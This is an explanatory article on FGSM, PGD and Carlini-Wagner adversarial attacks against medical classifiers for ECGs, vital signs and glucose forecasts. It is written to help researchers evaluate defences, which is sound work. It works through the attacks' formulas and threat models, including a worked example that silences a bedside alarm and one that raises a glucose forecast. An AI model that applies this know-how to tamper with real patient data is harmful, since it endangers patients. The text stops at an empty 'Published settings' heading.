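# FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks as tests of adversarial defences on ECG, vital-sign and tabular medical data

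## Sensor data, classifiers and adversarial examples

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) are algorithms that compute small changes to an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. Computer scientists devised them for image classifiers. Researchers now also run them on their own classifiers for ECGs, vital signs and patient records, often to show that a defence works.

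A classifier here is a function that takes an array of numbers and returns a raw score, or logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Whether a change to the array counts as small depends on what its numbers represent, and medical data differ considerably from pixels in this respect.

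### Traces, streams and rows

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In digital form it is a list of voltages at equal intervals of time. Each lead is the voltage between particular electrodes and gives a view of the heart from one direction. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads and a smartwatch has one. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows the header of a typical hospital file, which lists twelve leads, 500 samples a second (500 Hz), 7,500 samples per lead and 1,000 stored units to the millivolt. The file therefore holds 90,000 numbers covering 15 seconds. Four of the leads can be calculated from leads I and II, so these numbers are not all independent. For example, lead III is lead II minus lead I, and the first samples in that file are 28 for lead I, 7 for lead II and −21 for lead III.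 An attack that changes every lead independently breaks this relation.

Three public ECG datasets recur in the literature on attacks.

| Dataset | Public recordings | Leads | Sampling rate | Length | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 48, from 47 people | 2 | 360 Hz | about 30 min | usually five groups of heartbeat |
| PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | 8,528 | 1 | 300 Hz | 9 to 61 s | normal, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm, noise |
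| CPSC2018 | 6,877 | 12 | 500 Hz | 6 to 144 s | normal and eight abnormalities |

*MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes the oldest dataset, which contains recordings made at a Boston hospital between 1975 and 1979, with cardiologists' labels on about 110,000 single beats. Because each label applies to a single beat, researchers usually cut the recordings into short segments. *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018) describes a simple method for this. The method resamples one lead to 125 Hz, splits it into 10-second windows and scales each window to run from 0 to 1. It then finds the R-peaks (the tall spike in each beat), takes a segment from each peak lasting 1.2 times the typical beat interval, and pads the end with zeros so that all segments have the same length. Each segment is one input, labelled as one of five classes: normal and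 related beats, supraventricular, ventricular, fusion, or paced and unclassifiable. The added zeros are part of the model's input, so an attack can change them unless the evaluator forbids it, even though they don't represent any heartbeat signal.

Each example in CinC 2017 is a whole recording. The dataset comes from a contest run by PhysioNet (a public archive of physiological recordings) and the Computing in Cardiology conference. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports 5,076 normal recordings, 758 with atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), 2,415 with some other rhythm and 279 too noisy to read. The labels deserve some caution. Experts relabelled the 1,129 recordings in the contest's hidden test set on which the best algorithms disagreed most, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of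 0.245, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These recordings were selected because they were hard, but the result shows that the correct label for such cases is open to argument.

CPSC2018, the dataset from the China Physiological Signal Challenge, has 476 recordings with more than one diagnosis and 27 that run past the published maximum of 60 seconds, according to the ECGBench catalogue's page *cpsc 2018 china physiological signal challenge 2018*. Researchers therefore trim the dataset before using it, so two studies on CPSC2018 may use different inputs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) drop the recordings with several labels, which leaves 6,400, and cut or zero-pad the rest to 60 seconds. They also discard leads V3 to V6 on the ground that other leads determine them, but this is true of leads III,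 aVR, aVL and aVF, not of the chest leads.

Vital signs arrive more slowly and from several instruments at once. A model takes them in windows, each a table with time along one axis and the measured variables along the other. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses OhioT1DM, which holds glucose readings taken about every five minutes from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, so an hour of glucose is about 12 numbers. It also uses a sepsis dataset with hourly entries for more than 60,000 intensive-care patients and up to 40 variables an hour. Many of the cells are empty because clinicians don't order blood tests every hour.

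A tabular patient record has no time axis. Each patient is one row, with numerical columns such as age or a laboratory value beside categorical ones such as sex or diagnosis. The hospital ECG file described above includes a small record of this kind: age 74, male, diagnosis 426783006, the code for a normal rhythm. Adding 1 to the age gives another plausible patient, but adding 1 to the diagnosis code does not give a slightly different diagnosis. Models usually replace a categorical column with yes/no columns, one for each category, and a value of 0.03 in the column for "male" has no meaning either.

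### Scaling

Before training, researchers almost always rescale the data, and they do it in different ways. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Standardisation, also known as z-scoring, subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Kachuee and colleagues use min-max scaling on MIT-BIH, while *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification* (2024) standardises beats from the same recordings. Chen and colleagues divide each lead in CPSC2018 by its maximum, so values lie between −1 and 1.

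The choice of scaling determines how large a voltage change an attack of a given size represents. In an ECG window that runs from −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts with a standard deviation of 0.25 millivolts, a change of 0.01 corresponds to 20 microvolts after min-max scaling, 15 after division by the maximum and 2.5 after standardisation. The file headers in PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* give 1,000 units to the millivolt, so if a model takes the stored numbers as they are, a change of 0.01 is only a hundredth of a microvolt. Kachuee and colleagues scale each window separately, so the same scaled change is a larger voltage in a patient with tall beats than in a patient with flat ones.

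### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, while its correct label stays the same. For example, a model may classify an altered ECG trace of atrial fibrillation as normal when a cardiologist still reads it as atrial fibrillation.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, produced adversarial ECG traces for a 13-layer network that they had trained on CinC 2017. Their attack, a smoothed form of PGD, changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the test recordings that it had first classified correctly. They also checked whether clinicians would still put the altered traces in the same class as the originals, which many evaluations assume. Two clinicians compared 250 pairs of original and attacked traces and, on average, judged that both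 traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs. In 2026, Elnawawy and colleagues still describe deep networks as vulnerable, and they use FGSM, PGD and C&W against models that predict glucose, mortality and sepsis.

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the whole list of changes, one entry for each value in the input. Two measures of its size are in common use:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

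The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Suppose an attacker shifts all 9,000 samples of a 30-second, 300 Hz recording by 10 microvolts. The ℓ∞ norm is 10 microvolts and the ℓ2 norm is about 949 microvolts. Changing only one sample by 949 microvolts gives the same ℓ2 norm but produces a clearly visible spike of nearly a millivolt. The ℓ2 norm of an evenly spread change also grows with the length of the input, so an ℓ2 figure for a single beat of 150 samples cannot be applied directly to a whole recording.

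The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, and it can be interpreted only if the norm and data scale are stated. For example, "ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞ on min-max scaled beats" lets an attacker change each sample in a beat by up to one hundredth of that beat's range.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients through the target model. For example, an attacker with a copy of the arrhythmia network inside a wearable monitor can calculate how changing each voltage sample affects each logit. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a change to the input using one model and then tries it on another. Someone without access to the monitor's network could train a substitute on CinC 2017, attack that, and hope the monitor misclassifies the altered trace too.

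Evaluators report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy or attack success rate, which are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. If a model classifies 90 of 100 traces correctly before an attack and 36 after it, its robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts only the 90 initially correct traces (54 of 90), and 64% if the evaluator counts all 100. Han and colleagues' 74% is a success rate among initially correct traces.

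Some studies report neither. Chen and colleagues' "ACCrobust" score multiplies accuracy on clean data by average accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, up to ε = 0.3 on MIT-BIH. Because the average includes small budgets, the score can be well above the model's accuracy at the largest one.

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. For each batch of heartbeats, the developer generates attacked versions against the current model, keeps the cardiologists' labels, and trains the model on the attacked heartbeats with those labels.

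### Who could alter the data, and where

An attacker might be able to alter an ECG trace at the sensor, the wireless link, the app or the stored file. For the CinC 2017 recordings, a user held two electrodes. According to Clifford and colleagues, the device sent the signal to a phone or tablet as sound, on a 19 kHz carrier that the microphone picked up. An app on the phone then uploaded the recording automatically (PhysioNet, 2017), and the trace was stored as a 16-bit file.

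Interference at the sensor is the hardest kind to carry out precisely. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who beams radio signals at a device that measures muscle activity, disturbing the signal before the device digitises it. The disturbance must still be effective after passing through the air, the wiring that acts as an antenna, the amplifier and the converter. The attacker therefore cannot simply set individual samples to chosen values, which FGSM and related attacks assume is possible.

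That assumption becomes more realistic further along the data path. Elnawawy and colleagues suppose an attacker who gains write access between sensor and app through a Bluetooth exploit, insecure middleware or malware. The attacker can also read the other data on the phone, and so can keep a false heart rate consistent with the patient's blood pressure. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) considers hospital monitoring, with the attacker between the bedside sensor and the central station. It distinguishes three levels of power: control of one data stream, control of two streams altered separately, and control of two streams kept consistent with each other, for instance by making the optical pulse signal lag the ECG by the right amount.

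A stored file is the easiest target to edit precisely, and the person with a motive to do so may be an insider. Han and colleagues mention biased clinical trials and insurance claims, as well as attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an ECG recorded in a clinic is a legal document, but nobody can confirm that one recorded elsewhere is authentic.

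In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 devices with US regulatory authorisation and judged 11 susceptible to the injection of false data. The possible entry points included Bluetooth, the Android system, a cloud interface and, for one arrhythmia product, the portable ECG monitors that supply its data. The count is based on known vulnerabilities in connected equipment, so it is evidence that an attacker could gain access but doesn't show that anyone has used an adversarial example on a patient.

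An attacker who can rewrite the data stream could substitute another patient's trace instead of computing a small perturbation. Small changes are useful only where a clinician, the patient or an automatic check would catch a large one. In the glucose system of Elnawawy and colleagues, the patient approves each insulin dose, so the false reading has to look reasonable.

Few of these attackers would have the model's weights, but evaluators commonly give them to the attacker. The main reason is that a fully informed attacker can make any change within the perturbation budget that a less informed one might find, so a model that no permitted change can fool is safe from both. Resistance to a poorly informed attacker does not give the same assurance about a better informed one. Secrecy is also weak protection here, because the standard datasets are public and the entries of 70 of the 75 teams in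 the CinC 2017 contest are under open-source licences. Gradients also let evaluators run the test with little computation.

However, the argument has a gap because it concerns every change within the budget, whereas FGSM, PGD and C&W each try only some of them. If they fail, a successful change may still exist. A "white-box" attacker also does not always know about the defence. In the white-box tests of Elnawawy and colleagues, the attacker has the prediction model's gradients but does not know about the anomaly detector that screens the model's inputs, and makes no attempt to evade it.

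## How FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack work

FGSM and PGD are two ways of solving the same optimisation problem. Given a perturbation budget ε, they look for the change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. C&W turns the problem round. It has no budget, and looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

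minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, sort attacks on tabular data into the same two groups, which they call bounded and unbounded.

All three attacks rely on a gradient with respect to the input. The gradient of the loss, for example, has one number for each input value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes this gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

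Suppose a bedside alarm uses four standardised vital signs: heart rate, respiratory rate, blood oxygen saturation (SpO2) and temperature. It multiplies them by the weights 0.8, 0.6, −1.0 and 0.2, then adds the results and a constant to get an alarm logit z. The logit for "no alarm" is always 0, so the alarm sounds when z is positive. Suppose also that a deteriorating patient has z = 0.52, so the alarm correctly sounds, and an attacker wants to silence it.

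### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear near the input. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term on the right contains only one input value, and the ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time, by moving every value the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

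x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

A value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that dominates it, whatever the size of gᵢ, because an ℓ∞ budget limits how far each value can move separately, not the total movement.

In the alarm example, the loss rises as the logit z falls, so the gradient's signs are opposite to those of the weights. FGSM therefore lowers heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature by ε and raises SpO2 by ε. The logit falls by ε × (0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2) = 2.6ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.52/2.6 = 0.20, and any larger ε silences the alarm. If one standard deviation is 15 beats a minute, 5 breaths a minute, 2.5 percentage points of SpO2 and 0.6 °C, an ε of 0.20 changes the readings by 3 beats a minute, 1 breath a minute, 0.5 percentage points and 0.12 °C.

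The more inputs a model has, the smaller the changes an attack needs to make to each one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by εmn. For example, if a linear model of a 9,000-sample ECG has weights that are all 0.05 or −0.05, FGSM with ε = 0.01 shifts the logit by 4.5. Randomly raising or lowering each sample by 0.01 typically shifts it by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out.

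A model can therefore tolerate sensor noise and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. A network trained on images with random noise of the same size added still misclassified 86.2%, while adversarial training with FGSM reduced the error to 17.9%.

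For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. It raised the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling a 3 from a 7. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging change, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

The formula above is the untargeted version, which pushes the model away from the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one. The targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants. Han and colleagues used both targeted and untargeted attacks on ECGs. They pushed atrial fibrillation traces towards "normal", because that error could leave a patient untreated, and accepted any wrong class for the other traces.

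An attacker on a live data stream may not know the correct label. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) describes an "unsupervised" FGSM for brain recordings (EEG), by Zhang and colleagues, that replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction. It differs from standard FGSM only on inputs that the model already gets wrong.

### PGD

A gradient computed at the clean input describes the loss only close to that input. If the loss curves, a full step of ε may go past the worst point or in a poor direction. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. An ℓ∞ attack runs as follows:

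1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ by adding to each input value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by resetting any value that lies more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

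xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

If a clean ECG sample is 0.40 and ε is 0.02, the attack can move the sample between 0.38 and 0.42. If a step would take it to 0.425, the attack clips it to 0.42. Some evaluators also apply limits from the data. The PGD attack in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) clips each value to the ε budget and to any bounds implicit in the input domain.

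Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its Euclidean length exceeds ε. Values with large gradients therefore move further than values with small ones.

The random start matters because a deep network's loss has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers the loss. An attack that always starts from the clean input reaches the same maximum each time. With random starts, an evaluator can run PGD several times on each input and count the model as robust on that input only if every run fails. On an adversarially trained digit classifier with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under 20 100-step runs.

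Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will not find much higher losses than PGD does. The conjecture is based on experiments with image networks from 2017, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. It also doesn't cover models whose gradients carry no useful information.

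PGD has a second use, in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim of a robust model as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the model's weights: the average over the data of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting inputs performs the outer minimisation. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) applies this to ECGs with a 20-step PGD, but gives the clean and attacked versions of each recording equal weight in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same equal weighting with FGSM.

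PGD cannot do better than FGSM on the alarm model, because the model is linear and its gradient has the same signs everywhere. Every step pushes heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature down and SpO2 up. After enough steps, all four values reach the edge of the budget, where FGSM put them in one step, and the projection keeps them there. PGD therefore also flips the alarm at ε = 0.20, with a change of ℓ2 length √(4 × 0.20²) = 0.40.

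PGD can do worse, however, if its steps are too few or too small. With ε = 0.20 and α = 0.05, a value that starts at the wrong edge of the allowed range needs eight steps to reach the other edge. If an evaluator starts at the clean input and takes only five steps of 0.01, each value moves by 0.05, the logit falls to 0.39 and the alarm still sounds.

Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is small, a deep network's loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. Similar scores from the two attacks may therefore mean only that the budget was small.

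### BIM and MI-FGSM

Studies sometimes report two similar attacks as PGD. The first is the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), also known as iterative FGSM. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step, clipping after each step so that every pixel stays within ε of the original. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this clipping is the same as PGD's projection. BIM differs from PGD in that it starts at the clean input.

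Some versions of BIM leave out the clipping. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the total perturbation can never exceed ε. According to the same paper, PGD needs clipping because it starts away from the original input and can use any step size.

Han and colleagues start their "PGD" attack from the clean ECG, so it is in effect BIM. Running it again on the same trace gives the same result, so restarts cannot strengthen it. They then use that result as the starting point for their smoothed attack, SAP. Chowdhury and Hossain define PGD for EEG with a uniform random start between −ε and ε. Two studies that both report "PGD with 20 steps" may therefore have run different attacks, and a reader has to check the formula.

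The second relative is the momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It replaces the current gradient with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The ℓ1 norm in the first line, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total is kept, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to BIM.

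The running total is mainly meant to improve transfer attacks. Repeated small steps can fit a perturbation so closely to one network that it fails on another. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on an image classifier called Inception v3 and then tried them on Inception v4. On Inception v3, FGSM had a success rate of 72.3%, and BIM and MI-FGSM both reached 100%. On Inception v4, the rates were 48.8% for MI-FGSM, 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for BIM, so BIM transferred less well than FGSM despite being the stronger white-box attack.

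| Attack | Starting point | Direction of each step | What keeps it within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | clean input | sign of the gradient | a single step of size ε |
| BIM | clean input | sign of the current gradient | clipping, or steps of ε/T |
| MI-FGSM | clean input | sign of the accumulated gradient | steps of ε/T |
| PGD | random point within the budget | sign of the current gradient | projection after every step |

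### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wanted an attack strong enough to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They developed three attacks, each for a different norm, and the attacks succeeded on every image they tried. In medical studies, "C&W" usually means the ℓ2 version.

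The condition "the model misclassifies x + δ" is either true or false, so it gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that falls smoothly and is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded. They then minimised distance and f together. For an untargeted attack the problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Z_y − max_{j≠y} Z_j , −κ )

where Z_y is the logit of the correct class for the altered input and Z_j are the other logits. The first term keeps the change short. The difference between the logits in the second term is the margin by which the correct class leads, and it is positive for as long as the model is right. The original attack is targeted and uses the best other logit minus the logit of the chosen class.

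Using logits instead of probabilities makes a large practical difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss. They attribute this to logits changing almost linearly between the clean input and the adversarial one, while the softmax flattens the probabilities when the model is confident. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a range too wide for any single value of c to balance the loss against distance.

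The constant κ (kappa) sets the margin by which the wrong class must lead. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once a wrong class ties for the highest logit, and the optimiser then only shortens the change. With a larger κ, the term keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. These high-confidence examples are more likely to transfer to other models, and Carlini and Wagner used them to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a distilled one. In the alarm example, κ = 1 requires a logit of −1 and nearly triples the length of the change, from 0.364 to 1.064. Because κ is measured in units of the model's logits, the same value can be much harder to reach on one network than on another.

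The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack has to search for it. In the alarm model, while the alarm still sounds, the best change for a given c is −(c/2) times the weights, which leaves a logit of 0.52 − 1.02c. With c = 0.4, the optimiser stops at a logit of 0.112 and the attack fails, because a larger change would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the logit term. The logit reaches zero at about c = 0.51.

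Carlini and Wagner find this threshold by binary search, raising c after a failure, lowering it after a success, and repeating the whole optimisation each time. This repetition makes C&W much slower than FGSM. If c is far too large, the misclassification term outweighs the distance term, and gradient descent on a real network ends with a larger change than necessary.

An image attack must also produce a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping during the optimisation can disrupt optimisers that remember earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner change the variable. They let the optimiser choose an unrestricted number uᵢ for each pixel and compute the pixel as

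xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For limits a and b, the formula becomes a + (b − a)(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)/2.

An ECG voltage has no natural lower and upper limits a and b. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) state that time-series measurements have no such constraints, and they omit them from their version of C&W. Image software used unchanged can fail on a standardised ECG, which contains negative values. The formula for the range 0 to 1 gives no negative number for any u, so the attack cannot represent even the clean trace.

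The substitution works on min-max scaled heartbeats, but the limits are only the lowest and highest points of that recording window, so the attack can never raise the tallest R-peak. Samples near a limit also move less for the same change in u. A small change moves a sample at 0.5 about 25 times as far as one at 0.01. If the data have no real limits, the simplest solution is to optimise δ directly. If the evaluator knows the amplifier's voltage range, that can also supply the limits.

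### Why C&W scores are not directly comparable with FGSM and PGD scores

For a linear model, the smallest ℓ2 change moves the input straight towards the boundary between the classes, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. He and colleagues give the formula for this change when describing DeepFool, another attack. The ℓ2 length of the alarm's weights is √(0.64 + 0.36 + 1.00 + 0.04) = 1.428, so the smallest change has length 0.52/1.428 = 0.364. An ideal C&W attack finds this change.

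| | FGSM and PGD | Smallest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −0.200 | −0.204 |
| Respiratory rate | −0.200 | −0.153 |
| SpO2 | +0.200 | +0.255 |
| Temperature | −0.200 | −0.051 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.200 | 0.255 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 0.400 | 0.364 |

Each change is the best possible in its own norm but exceeds the limit in the other. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.22 allows the FGSM change, which silences the alarm, but not the C&W change, which moves SpO2 by 0.255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.38 allows the C&W change but not the FGSM change. The same alarm can therefore pass or fail on the same patient, depending on which attack is paired with which norm.

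Clipping the C&W change to fit the ℓ∞ budget can make C&W look weaker than FGSM, because the clipped change is no longer the solution C&W found. If an evaluator cuts the heart rate and SpO2 changes to 0.20 and leaves the others alone, the logit falls only to 0.058 and the alarm still sounds. FGSM brings the logit to zero within the same limits.

The attacks' scores also measure different things. FGSM and PGD give a robust accuracy at a stated ε. C&W gives a distance for each input and, with no cap on that distance, succeeds on almost every input, so a 100% attack success rate does not by itself show that a model is fragile. An evaluator can make the distances informative by reporting, for example, the share of ECGs for which C&W needed an ℓ2 change longer than 0.5. That share is the robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and can be compared with the result of PGD at the same ℓ2 budget. On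 the linear alarm, a single ℓ2 gradient step of length 0.364 gives exactly the C&W change, so the norm accounts for the whole difference in the table. On a deep network, how well each attack searches also affects the results.

Some published "CW" results are comparable with PGD results because they come from a different attack than the original Carlini-Wagner one. Mądry and colleagues used the C&W logit-based loss but optimised it with PGD inside a fixed ℓ∞ budget, without searching for the smallest change that fools the network. Their adversarially trained network for the CIFAR-10 image dataset had an accuracy of 46.8% under this attack and 45.8% under ordinary 20-step PGD.

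### Recordings with several diagnoses

The formulas so far assume that each input has one correct class. A patient can have atrial fibrillation and a conduction defect at the same time, so a multi-label ECG model computes a separate probability for each diagnosis. It reports each one whose logit exceeds a threshold, usually zero.

When a recording can have several diagnoses, FGSM and PGD need only a new loss, the sum of one cross-entropy term for each diagnosis. The gradient of this sum weights each diagnosis by the gap between its predicted probability and its true label. Suppose the model correctly predicts atrial fibrillation with a logit of 0.3 and a bundle branch block (a conduction defect) with a logit of 4. The weights are about 0.43 and 0.02, so the attack mainly lowers the atrial fibrillation logit at first. Once that logit has fallen to −3, the model no longer predicts atrial fibrillation,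 but the weight has risen to 0.95 and the attack still mainly lowers the same logit. An evaluator who wants to suppress one diagnosis should use that diagnosis's term alone, and one who wants every label wrong should drop each term once its label has flipped.

C&W needs a larger change, because the diagnoses do not compete and "correct logit minus best other logit" has no meaning. Let sₖ be +1 if diagnosis k is present and −1 if it is absent. Then sₖZₖ is positive whenever the model is right about k, and it can serve as the margin. To cause any error at all, the attacker minimises

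‖δ‖₂² + c · max( minₖ sₖZₖ , −κ )

which attacks whichever diagnosis is closest to its threshold. Replacing minₖ with maxₖ demands an error on every diagnosis, which is much harder. The evaluator has to say which of these counts as success, since a model that looks fragile under the first definition may look robust under the second.

### Forecasts

A glucose model outputs a number, so an attack has no wrong class to aim for. Maximising the squared error (ŷ − y)² instead, where ŷ is the forecast and y is the patient's later glucose value, pushes the forecast further in whichever direction it is already wrong. If the model forecasts 65 mg/dL and the true value turns out to be 68, the attack lowers the forecast further, which makes the warning of low glucose more urgent. The dangerous error is a forecast high enough to hide the coming low or prompt more insulin. If the forecast is exactly right,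 the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. A real attacker also cannot know y, because it is a future value.

It makes more sense to choose a direction and attack the forecast itself. To raise it with FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ŷ(x))

PGD repeats the same step with projection. For C&W, the attacker sets a threshold T, such as 100 mg/dL, and minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(T − ŷ(x + δ), −κ), where κ is now in mg/dL. Chowdhury and Hossain credit Meng and colleagues with an early white-box targeted attack on regression models for EEG. Attack success also needs a different measure, such as the average shift in the forecast or the share of forecasts that cross a clinical threshold.

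### Padded recordings

Zero-padding can make up most of an input. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) pads CinC 2017 recordings shorter than 9,000 samples with equal numbers of zeros on both sides and cuts longer ones to their first 9,000. A 9-second recording at 300 Hz has 2,700 samples, so 6,300 of the 9,000 input values, or 70%, are padding.

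No attacker at the sensor, on the wireless link or in the stored file could alter these zeros, because the software adds them later. The evaluator should therefore define a mask m that is 1 for recorded samples and 0 for padding, and multiply the change by it:

x′ = x + ε · m · sign(g)

In PGD the mask applies to the random start and to every step, and in C&W the optimiser changes only the recorded samples. If the attack smooths its perturbation, the mask has to be applied after the smoothing, because smoothing can spread the change into the padding. The mask must be based on the recording's length, because an ECG trace crosses zero many times and marking every zero as padding would also exclude real samples from the attack.

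### Overlapping windows

Monitoring models usually read a stream through a sliding window. If a glucose model uses the last 12 readings and moves forward one reading at a time, each reading appears in 12 successive windows. An evaluator who attacks each window separately may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. No single data stream can contain both values, so the result exaggerates what an attacker could do.

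The remedy is to define one perturbation δ for the whole stream and apply the matching section to each window. The attacker then maximises the sum of the losses over all windows, and the gradient for a reading is the sum of its gradients in every window that contains it. If a reading's gradient is +0.3 in one window and −0.5 in another, the total is −0.2, so FGSM lowers the reading. This helps the attack on the second window and hurts the attack on the first. C&W counts ‖δ‖₂² once and adds a margin term for each window whose prediction the attacker needs to change. A model can be more robust to this shared perturbation than to separate attacks on its windows.

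If the software rescales every window separately, the shared perturbation has to be in the original units, and the gradient has to pass through the scaling step.

Live attacks are further restricted because the attacker cannot alter readings that have already reached the model and does not yet know later ones. Chen and colleagues, in *ECGadv*, dealt with a related problem, in which an attacker injects interference without knowing exactly when the ECG device starts recording. They optimised one perturbation for its average effect over many possible time shifts, and let the attacker set how long the interference lasts. In simulation, these perturbations had a 99.64% success rate against the ECG classifier they tested. They lacked the equipment to try the perturbations on a physical device.

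## Perturbation budgets and step settings

The evaluator has to choose the settings for each attack. FGSM needs only ε. PGD also needs a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. C&W needs the margin κ, a starting value for c, the number of values of c to try and the number of optimisation steps for each value.

### Published settings

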